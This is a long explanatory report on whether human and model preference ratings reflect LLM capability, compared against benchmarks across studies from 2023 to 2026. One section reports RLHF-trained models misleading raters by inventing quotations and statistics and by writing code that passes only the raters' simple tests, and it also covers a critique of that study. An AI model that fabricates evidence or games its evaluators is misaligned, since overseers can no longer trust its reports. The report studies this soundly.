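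DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, relied even less on preference ratings to evaluate its 2026 flagship. The contents list of *DeepSeek V4* shows standard benchmarks on pages 36 to 41 and real-world tasks on pages 41 to 44, covering Chinese writing, search, office work and coding agents. Even if the real-world section were all preference data, it would take up about three of the eight pages of evaluation.

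*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's model won 62.7% of pairwise comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro on functional writing and lost 34.1%. On the most difficult writing prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 won 52.0% of comparisons with it and lost 45.9%. DeepSeek presents these as results about Chinese writing, one of the main uses of its products, and supports its broader claims about capability with other evidence.

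Much of that support is a table of test scores, which can show whether a model matches its competitors on each test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, DeepSeek lists V4-Pro at 87.5%, the same as GPT-5.4 and below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 91.0%. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, V4-Pro scores 57.9%, compared with 45.3% for GPT-5.4 and 75.6% for Gemini.

DeepSeek's overall claim was also more modest than those of 2023. McGuire reports in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the company rated V4 as equal, in reasoning and in work as an agent, to commercial models released about half a year earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated from its own evaluation that the leading Chinese models trailed the leading American ones by roughly eight months. To check that it was running V4 properly, CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's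 published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Such a check is fairly easy with a fixed test, but harder with a preference study, which needs similar raters and a commercial model that hasn't changed.

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model aimed partly at Korean users, divides its evaluation into English benchmarks, Korean benchmarks and a benchmark of Korean office work. None of the three parts is a human preference study. The most notable exception to this pattern is Llama 4, whose launch in 2025 prominently featured an Arena score.

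Papers that report human ratings now often use them to supplement other tests. *QUEST* (2026), which describes an agent that writes research reports, does this. Four annotators ranked the agent's reports against those of three other systems on 100 tasks, without knowing which system wrote which. QUEST's average rank was 2.29, close behind Google's commercial system at 2.09 and further behind OpenAI's at 1.83. The annotators considered readability, insight, comprehensiveness and whether the report followed instructions. The listed criteria did not include factual accuracy, so the ranking could not replace the benchmark scores it accompanied.

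Developers of open models also publish scored comparisons in which their models lose to commercial ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models released that November, includes a test in which models look for known errors in research papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of them, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5%. Together, the six open-weight models found 526 different errors, fewer than the 555 that GPT-6 Astra found alone.

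## Studies that gave the same models both preference ratings and benchmarks

The launch studies of 2023 mostly measured preference alone, and Meta's benchmark scores were for a base model, not the assistant that people rated. Measuring the same models both ways tests more directly whether preference ratings indicate capability. Three teams published such results in May and June 2023, and each found models for which the two measures gave strongly conflicting results.

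### Imitation models from Berkeley

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined what an open model gains from imitation, meaning training on a commercial model's outputs. Seven of the eight researchers had also built Koala, an assistant that people couldn't tell from ChatGPT, according to Google's leaked memo.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" collected about 50,000 English conversations from ShareGPT, a website where users posted their chats, plus 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. It then fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (words and word fragments) of training data.

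The researchers hired 71 raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, at roughly $15 an hour. Raters saw one answer from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The study used 255 prompts, and a majority vote among three raters decided each pair. Raters found about 70% of the best imitation model's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Ratings rose with the size of the base model but soon levelled off as the team added imitation data. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

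The team also tested the models on MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. Training on more of the broad imitation data did not improve on the base model's score on any of them, and some scores fell. On Natural Questions, LLaMA 13B scored 20% before this training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

Some of the contrast comes from the choice of prompts. Gudibande and colleagues removed coding and non-English prompts from the human study because crowd workers could not review them reliably. When they sorted 50 random ShareGPT queries by hand, 16% were about coding and 14% were not in English. Removing such prompts makes raters more likely to catch errors, but the remaining prompts are less likely to represent what people ask. If the 70% result held for the remaining 70% of requests, the imitation model would be equal or better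 on between 49% of all requests (if it lost every removed prompt) and 79% (if it lost none).

HumanEval tests coding, which the raters never saw, so a low score doesn't contradict their votes. The Natural Questions and MMLU results are harder to dismiss because the human study kept ordinary factual questions, and general question answering made up another 16% of the sampled queries.

### Two answers in the same style

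One printed example shows how a rater could miss the difference. The prompt is a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both train a program by trial and error. REINFORCE tries out actions and makes those that led to high total reward more likely. This is noisy, because a bad action can be followed by high reward through luck. An actor-critic method adds a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The program can then compare an action's result with that estimate, which removes much of the noise.

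ChatGPT's answer correctly explains that actor-critic methods use an additional network to estimate the value of each state, which reduces the variance of the updates. The imitation model's answer has the same layout, with an introductory paragraph, a list of differences, and a closing paragraph that begins with "Overall". But its list claims that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. It also claims that actor-critic methods learn the policy and the actor together while REINFORCE learns them separately, but the actor is the policy, as the answer's own first sentence indicates. Gudibande and colleagues judged the answer completely inaccurate.

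Someone who has studied reinforcement learning would spot this within seconds, but a crowd worker would have to look up both methods and check each item. Otherwise, the worker would see two tidy, confidently worded answers that use the same vocabulary.

Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the models had come to match ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the LLaMA base model did so 13% of the time. This rose to 50% after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data, and to 81% after 150 million. A second answer from ChatGPT itself contained a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 rated 57% of the base model's answers as authoritative in tone, and 99% after the first 20 million tokens. Imitation training therefore made the models' style almost match ChatGPT's, while their benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. The researchers inferred that raters had favored the models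 because of their style. That is plausible, but they didn't vary style while holding content fixed, so we can't tell from this study alone how many votes style changed.

### Narrow training data and larger base models

Imitating ChatGPT on a single task did raise a benchmark score. The team gave ChatGPT examples from Natural Questions and had it write 6,000 similar questions with answers of a few words. Training on these pairs raised LLaMA 13B's score on Natural Questions from 20% to 27%, most of the way to ChatGPT's 31%, and the 7B model's score from 17% to 22%.

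The 6,000 pairs are unlikely to have contained many of the facts in the test. They more probably taught the model to retrieve facts it had already seen in pretraining and to state them in the form the test requires. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches a listed one. If asked when the Dodgers last won the World Series, a model trained on the short pairs would reply "1988", which is the listed answer. A model trained on chat might give the same year in a friendly sentence and be marked wrong. The 12-point gap between the two fine-tuned 13B models may therefore reflect how they phrase answers as well as what they know. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating one specific behaviour is far more feasible than imitating everything ChatGPT can do.

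Assistants built on larger base models did better on both the ratings and the benchmarks. The team estimated that a base model learns from about 1,000 times as much data as the imitation set contained, and a larger one retains more of it. Fine-tuning then brings out that knowledge in the answers. Raters evidently noticed some of the difference, so their votes did carry information about capability, but the votes didn't show how far the best of these models still was from ChatGPT.

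### One base model and twelve datasets

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, approached the problem from the other side. They kept the base model the same and changed the fine-tuning data, training LLaMA 13B separately on twelve datasets. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. These six datasets show the pattern:

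| Fine-tuning data | Average answer length in the data, in tokens | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval, best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 |
| FLAN V2 | 31 | 3.2% | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 |
| Chain-of-thought | 53 | 6.0% | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 |
| Alpaca | 65 | 21.9% | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 63.1% | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 |
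| OpenAssistant | 213 | 58.1% | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 70.5% | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 |

FLAN V2, a collection of academic language tasks with short answers, gave the best MMLU score of the twelve and the lowest win rate. The chain-of-thought data, made up of worked solutions, gave the best score in school mathematics, but the model trained on it won only 6% of its comparisons. The model trained on OpenAssistant's conversations won 58%, though it was barely better than its base model at knowledge or mathematics.

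Across all twelve datasets, win rate has a rank correlation of −0.14 with MMLU, 0.17 with GSM8K and 0.85 with HumanEval. GPT-4's preferences were therefore related to at least one measured capability, coding. One possible explanation is that training on very short answers made the models worse at writing complete functions, and GPT-4 also disliked short answers. HumanEval scores and win rates would then fall together even if GPT-4 had not assessed any code.

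Wang and colleagues found a much closer relationship with length. A model's win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in its answers. They also built a dummy judge that always picked the answer with the larger number of different tokens, and its win rates accounted for 91% of the variation in the win rates from GPT-4's judgments. They did not conclude that GPT-4 judged by length alone, and a longer answer may contain more useful content. But win rates alone do not show whether a model is more capable or just wordier.

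The team that built the assistant Tülu also ran a human study, with different raters from those at Berkeley. Eighteen researchers and students compared models on 332 prompts and could search the web to check answers. In this study, the votes largely agreed with the benchmarks. Raters preferred the 65B version of Tülu to the 7B version, but rated the 65B version noticeably below ChatGPT.

The raters also judged each answer on its own, marking it acceptable only if it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. Models sometimes ranked differently on acceptability than on preference. With GPT-4 as the judge, Tülu 7B had a higher win rate against davinci-003 (48.6%) than a 65B model trained only on human-written data (43.4%), but the human raters found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often. Pairs of raters agreed more on acceptability (0.84) than on which answer was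 better (0.72, with half credit when only one rater declared a tie).

### Guanaco and the raters who preferred it

Guanaco, the assistant that GPT-4 scored at 99.3% of ChatGPT's level, was not an imitation model. Dettmers and colleagues trained it on OpenAssistant's conversations, whose guidelines forbade volunteers to use GPT models. In *QLoRA*, they also reported ratings from Mechanical Turk workers on the same 80 prompts, which they converted to Elo scores:

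| Model | Elo, human raters, 80 prompts | Elo, GPT-4, 80 prompts | Elo, GPT-4, 953 prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 65B | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 | 62.2 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1010 | 879 | 860 | 36.6 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 | 1015 | about 70 |

The human scores imply that Guanaco 7B would win about 63% of comparisons with ChatGPT, despite its far lower MMLU score. The two Guanaco models' human scores are almost equal, although their MMLU scores are 26 points apart. GPT-4's ratings of the small model differed from the human ones, and on the larger set of prompts, from OpenAssistant's data, GPT-4 ranked ChatGPT above every Guanaco model.

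Fine-tuning changed the ratings far more than it changed MMLU scores. LLaMA 65B scored 63.4% on MMLU without fine-tuning, 63.9% after training on FLAN V2 and 62.2% as Guanaco. Yet GPT-4 gave the FLAN version only 48% of ChatGPT's score on the 80 prompts. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that a model can do well on MMLU without being a strong chatbot, and vice versa, and that models probably do better on a test when their training data resembles it. MMLU alone isn't enough either, because the FLAN model would be a poor choice for someone who wanted help drafting a letter.

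The raters often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it was lower when both models were strong. The researchers also disagreed about many of the answers when they compared Guanaco 65B with ChatGPT themselves. Raters can therefore split evenly between two models either because their tastes differ or because they see no difference.

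Even experts can miss errors in fluent answers. When asked to factorize 1833, Guanaco said it was prime, then gave a product of smaller primes that doesn't equal 1833. Dettmers and colleagues caught both mistakes, but the factorization they gave as correct, 3 × 17 × 43, equals 2193. The correct factorization is 3 × 13 × 47.

### Lost ability or the wrong answer format

A benchmark score can fall even when a model has lost no knowledge, because the scoring program requires answers in a certain form. In an extreme case, *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) reports that a base model scored 0 out of 200. Spot checks found correct reasoning, but the model did not reliably end its answers with the line the scorer required.

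Training a model on preferences can lower its benchmark scores. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that a Cantonese model's score on a test of Hong Kong law fell from 89.3% to 77.4% after its developers trained it on pairs in which the preferred answer was always the longer one. The model was instructed to give only the letter of the right option, but 29 of its 84 answers didn't start with a letter.

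Changing the answer format can reverse a benchmark result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a three-point loss in common-sense reasoning that appeared in all twelve fine-tuned versions of a model. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again but requested only a letter as the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the finding. The letter-only format did not work for every test, since the base model scored below chance with it on logic questions, which need written working.

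Prompt format also helps reconcile the 2023 studies. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ShareGPT data raised LLaMA 13B's MMLU score from 42.3% to 49.3% when the prompt contained no worked examples, but only from 46.4% to 47.7% when it contained five. The Berkeley team, which also used five examples, found no gain from a mixture made up largely of ShareGPT conversations. The examples probably showed the base model how to answer, which was much of what fine-tuning had taught it.

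In mathematics, by contrast, ShareGPT data raised the GSM8K score from 14.5% to 27.0% when the models wrote out their working, even though both models had eight examples to follow. When they had to answer directly, the score fell from 7% to 6%. Broad imitation data therefore seemed to improve step-by-step problem solving, which the Berkeley team had not tested with GSM8K. Wang and colleagues argued from their varied results that imitation could bring significant gains if the data covered enough skills.

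The small declines in the Berkeley study are therefore weak evidence that imitation destroyed knowledge. The gap to ChatGPT is much harder to explain by format. LLaMA 13B had not yet been tuned to chat when it scored 46.4% on MMLU with five examples, against ChatGPT's 69.9%. After training on ShareGPT, it scored 27% on GSM8K, against ChatGPT's 76%. Both teams acknowledged that ChatGPT may have seen some test questions in training, but Wang and colleagues pointed out that their human ratings also showed a gap.

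### What later models learned from stronger ones

The Berkeley paper concluded more broadly that imitation is a "false promise" and that developers should build better base models instead. Later work supports the emphasis on base models but not the idea that fine-tuning can teach only style.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested LIMA's theory by training two versions of Llama 3 8B, one on 1,000 general conversations from LIMA and the other on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. The chat version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same questions, it preferred the chat version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24%. Together, these figures imply that GPT-4o preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the questions. On questions that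 require combining several facts, however, the specialised version was both more accurate and more often preferred.

Sorting the errors by type showed that about 100 training examples were enough to fix most formatting mistakes, while reasoning kept improving with thousands more. A small dataset can therefore make a model seem fully trained long before it has learned the task.

In 2025, developers began to get large gains from distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. Unlike in 2023, those outputs included long worked reasoning. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on R1's reasoning. On every benchmark reported, it beat a model of the same size trained by large-scale trial and error. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that this open model and a 70B one also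 outperformed OpenAI's commercial o1-mini on coding and mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), Meta researchers found that adding randomly chosen reasoning examples brought steady gains, whereas the Berkeley curves had stayed flat as data was added.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares training on final answers alone with training that includes reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B solved 0.76% of GSM8K problems before training and 3.4% after training on questions and final answers. When the training included reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, it solved 52–55%. Format failures may account for part of the very low starting score, but the answers-only version had practised giving answers and still solved few problems. Reasoning helped much less on the harder MATH benchmark, where scores were 12–16%, compared with 11% for answers alone.

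Commercial developers now treat imitation as a threat. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 180 times the number of examples in the Berkeley dataset. It doesn't measure how much the three labs' models gained, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter.

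Facts have proved harder to transfer from one model to another than reasoning. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested the two separately. The facts were invented random tables that a model could only memorize, and the skill was combining known facts in a new branching order. The student model wrote its own attempts and learned from the teacher model's word-by-word predictions. Students whose teacher had the skill solved 79% of problems with unfamiliar structures, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students whose teacher knew extra facts recalled only 13% of them. On real tests, the same method raised mathematics scores by 6.5 points but did not improve factual recall.

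The limit on factual transfer from teacher to student depends on the training method. When Tang and Yang changed the objective to penalise the student more for giving low probability to outputs that were likely under the teacher, much of the transfer returned. The 2023 imitation models were trained on fixed ChatGPT text, which is closer to the changed objective, so their main problem was probably that the conversations contained few of the facts on the tests.

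He, Yen and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* that the effect of distillation also depends on the student's starting point. Distillation improved both reasoning and recall in a new model, but in one that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, it improved reasoning and slowed the learning of facts. By then the student had learned 67% of the facts about which the teacher was most confident and only 5% of those about which it was least confident, so most of the facts left to learn were those the teacher taught worst.

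### The part of the 2023 finding that survives

Crowd workers and model judges rated assistants as close to ChatGPT, or above it, when those assistants were far behind it on knowledge, mathematics and code, and this finding has held up. Format effects and missing coding prompts explain only part of the contrast between ratings and benchmarks. The 2024 experiment with Llama 3 reproduced the contrast on a single set of questions, though with a model judge. Wang and colleagues' human study suggests that careful raters who can look things up do better, but its models and prompts also differed from the Berkeley team's, which may have contributed to the better results.

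The finding about training now applies more narrowly, to modest amounts of general chat data and weak base models. Small open models trained on a teacher's worked reasoning have gained real skill, and they also pick up the teacher's manner. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a distilled model often used words such as "wait" and "maybe" and went back over earlier steps, while a model trained without a teacher almost never used such words. Those habits may help a model catch its mistakes, but a rater still has to check the answer to know whether they did.

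## Experiments that change an answer and watch the ratings

Gudibande and colleagues could not tell how many votes style had changed, because the answers their raters compared differed in both style and content. Researchers can separate the two by changing one feature of an answer, such as a fact or the tone, and seeing whether the ratings change. If nothing else in the answer changed, that feature caused the change in ratings.

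### Why a rater would go by presentation

A rater sees an answer's length, layout and tone as soon as it appears. Finding a factual error takes longer, because the rater has to read closely, suspect a particular claim, and then either know the truth or look it up and decide which source to believe.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how long it takes to check an answer. In the study, 475 online workers used online research to judge the accuracy of single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. They checked about 25 sentences an hour, and their verdicts matched high-quality reference labels 75% of the time. At that pace, checking every sentence in two ten-sentence answers would take 48 minutes. Few people will spend that long on one vote, so they judge the answers by what they can see without research.

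Judging an answer by its fluency and detail is sensible with human writers, who usually need some knowledge to produce both. Language models write fluently whether their answers are right or wrong. Readers might also use hedging as a cue. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Someone given one right and one wrong answer, who always chose the more confidently worded one and guessed when there was no difference, would pick the right one about 56% of the time.

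*Bias in the Loop* (2025) also provides direct evidence that people report fewer errors when reporting takes more effort. Participants reviewed labels that an AI system had suggested. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a label as wrong corrected significantly fewer labels and let more errors through. Extra pay for the top performers made no meaningful difference.

### How missed errors shrink the gap

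A simple model of a rater shows how this affects a win rate. Suppose an open assistant makes a serious error in a share $e_o$ of its answers, a commercial model does so in a smaller share $e_c$, and these errors are independent. The rater notices any given error with probability $d$. If the rater notices an error in only one answer, they vote for the other. Otherwise, they toss a coin.

The open assistant wins outright when the rater catches only the commercial model's error, which has probability $d e_c(1 - d e_o)$. It loses outright with probability $d e_o(1 - d e_c)$. The coin tosses split the remaining comparisons evenly, so the terms simplify to

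$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{d\,(e_o - e_c)}{2}$$

The true gap between the models' error rates is $e_o - e_c$, and the rater's detection rate multiplies it. The table below shows the open assistant's win rate if it makes errors in 40% of its answers and the commercial model in 10%. The last column replaces the fair coin with a mild preference for the open assistant's presentation.

| Errors the rater notices | Win rate if the rater otherwise tosses a fair coin | Win rate if the rater otherwise picks the open assistant 60% of the time |
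|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% | 41% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 47% | 56% |
| None | 50% | 60% |

A rater who notices every error still prefers the open assistant in 35% of comparisons, although it makes four times as many errors as the other model, because both answers are right or both are wrong in 58% of comparisons. If raters notice only 20% of the errors, the open assistant falls three points short of an even split, which is about the margin of error for 1,000 votes. If they notice half the errors but slightly prefer the open assistant's style, the two models tie.

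Raters also reject correct answers. If they see an error in a share $f$ of correct answers, the formula still holds with $d - f$ in place of $d$. A rater who rejects 60% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones is therefore no more useful than one who rejects 20% of wrong answers and no correct ones.

### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, came close to measuring $d$ directly. They took 40 general questions from the 80 that LMSYS had used for Vicuna, leaving out mathematics, coding, estimation and creative writing. For each question they had GPT-4 write a correct answer, three versions with factual errors of increasing severity, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. Each version came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. They checked the answers by hand and edited those that didn't match the request.

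They paired every version with every other, in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. The raters were 377 American workers on Mechanical Turk. Twenty "expert" raters, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs. All the votes went into Elo scores:

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
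| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd workers scored the long answer with several major errors 55 points above the short correct one, so they would be expected to choose it 58% of the time. The errors were obvious. One such answer, to a question about how to deal with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

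We can estimate detection rates from these scores with the rater model. When one answer is always wrong and the other always right, the wrong answer's win rate is $(1 - d)/2$, where $d$ is the detection rate. For the 100-word answers, this gives estimates of how often raters noticed errors and acted on them: about 5% for crowd workers and 7% for experts when there was a single minor error, 17% and 38% when there were several minor errors, and 19% and 65% when there were several major ones. These rates are detection minus false alarms, and they come from fitted scores rather than direct counts of how raters judged those pairs. If two models have error rates of 40% and 10%, the less accurate one would win 47% of the time with crowd workers who notice 19% of errors, and 40% of the time with experts who notice 65%.

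To test whether the crowd had missed the errors or had spotted them and cared more about something else, Wu and Aji asked raters to score accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, crowd workers rated the short answer with major errors 955 and the short correct one 963, so they had apparently not noticed the errors even when asked about accuracy separately. They may not have read very carefully, since the interface let them vote after 20 seconds, and reading two 100-word answers at 240 words a minute takes 50 seconds.

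The abstract states that answers with factual errors did better than short or ungrammatical ones. The crowd's ratings clearly show this for length, but the difference between major errors and bad grammar is only ten points. The experts ranked answers with bad grammar far above those with major errors, and they put the short correct answer level with the long one that had several minor errors.

The expert scores are imprecise because each version appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons. Every version also started at 1000, and 33 comparisons may be too few for a score to move as far as it should, so the experts' preferences were probably stronger than the scores show. Length is also hard to test because a 100-word answer usually contains more advice than a 50-word one, and a person who prefers the longer answer may want the extra advice.

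### Assertive and cautious wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of five models' answers. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty, and compared these answers with ones written without such instructions. The models summarized news articles, described products and explained how to do things. Crowd workers recruited through Prolific marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

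| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowd workers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers marked the fewest factual errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. If the researchers' sample was typical, the workers caught at most 9% of the errors in assertive answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 57% in cautious ones. Instructions to use simple or complex language affected the errors the workers marked much less.

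A separate group of raters also gave assertive answers slightly higher overall scores, and gave cautious answers the lowest. Across all the answers, perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledged that this correlation can't show cause, because better answers may sound more assured.

The experiment has three weaknesses. First, the instructions changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% of ordinary answers, so the researchers left refusals out. Second, the researchers' own sample was small. It had 300 answers across five kinds of instruction, or about 60 for each, so 24.6% is about 14 answers. Third, the researchers knew what they were testing.

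The third weakness is that the crowd's four judgements of each answer were combined by majority vote, so an error that only one worker caught wasn't counted. If each worker independently caught 30% of errors, the combined figure would be about 22%, close to the figure for ordinary answers. Individual workers may therefore have caught more errors than the table shows. But the same rule applied to all three tones, so it doesn't explain why the crowd marked fewer errors in assertive answers.

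The study also shows that people find it hard to judge facts separately from their general impression. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with one the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked these answers as containing more factual errors, even though being irrelevant to the prompt does not make an answer's facts less true.

Hedging can make people less likely to accept a correct answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that acceptance of correct messages fell from 87% to 49% when the system hedged them by mistake, though this happened with only 13 messages. In the rater model, hedging can raise $f$ as well as $d$.

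### More approval without more correct answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pushes an assistant towards answers people are predicted to like. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared a model's answers before and after this training instead of editing answers. People judged answers to the same questions from both versions of the model, without knowing which version had written them.

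In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so three minutes was enough to read roughly a fifth of one. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

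Wen and colleagues trained the reading model once on a predictor of Arena votes and once on a predictor of how people judged similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
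|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three. In the second row, the raters were wrong more often than chance. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on the trained programming model's code than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier.

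Raters' written comments help explain how this happened. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one invented it more convincingly. In one argument about academic publishing, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained programming model wrote tangled code with few separate functions, so raters gave up following the logic and relied on a handful of tests. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for that problem passed 58.3% of them, and its mistake was easy to find.

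When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, the models got more answers right and misled people much less often.

### A dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the model trained to answer questions about passages could learn little except persuasion in the original setup. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The predictor that scored the model's arguments was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

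Chandna and colleagues reran the training on Arena votes with full passages and a newer base model, Llama 3.1, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the old shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full passage seems to account for much of the improvement. They report that the original paper's first author defended withholding the full passage as deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help.

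The critique considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It has less bearing on the findings about raters, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Raters approved 30–47% of the wrong answers from the untrained models and a larger share of those from the trained ones. Two models that were correct about equally often received clearly different approval, which matters to anyone comparing an open assistant with a commercial model. How much preference training usually widens that difference is still unknown.

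### Padding, flattery and citations

Wu and Aji's raters preferred longer answers, but they may have wanted the extra content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to add length without adding information. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) became stronger and the rest stayed about the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

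On average, these people liked the exaggerated versions slightly less. They chose the flattering answer about half the time, while model judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. Across all five features, models that predict or replace human preferences disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The exception was lists, which people liked nearly as much as the models did.

This result partly contradicts the idea that raters favor any answer that looks impressive. When two answers make the same points, people can recognize padding. However, the experiment did not plant factual errors, so it shows which answers people prefer but not whether they would notice mistakes. The results also give reason not to treat a model judge's ratings as evidence of human biases or preferences.

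People respond to signs that somebody has checked an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed participants a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Citations raised trust even when they were random. Participants who opened the citations trusted the answers less, but they chose whether to open them, so those who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

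A label saying who wrote a text can also change how people judge it, though blind comparisons remove such labels. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked participants to rate the logic of comments and varied the stated author. Participants rated sound comments above fallacious ones by 0.42 points under the label "Human", 0.49 under "Human+AI" and 1.29 under "AI+Human".

### More time, knowledge and tools

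If raters miss errors because checking takes too much time or effort, making it easier should help. In Wen and colleagues' study, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for the reading questions. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) tested the effect of time experimentally and found that people with enough time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources better. The benefit depended on whether they could use an AI assistant. Among people with enough time, those without an assistant scored 44.3% on trustworthiness, while those who could consult one throughout scored 34.0%.

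*Is That Clear?* (2026) planted answers that broke one of the user's stated requirements. Participants who had first answered the model's clarifying questions spent less time reviewing its answer than those who hadn't, and they spent no longer on flawed answers than on sound ones. Asking clarifying questions may therefore lead people to read the model's answer less carefully.

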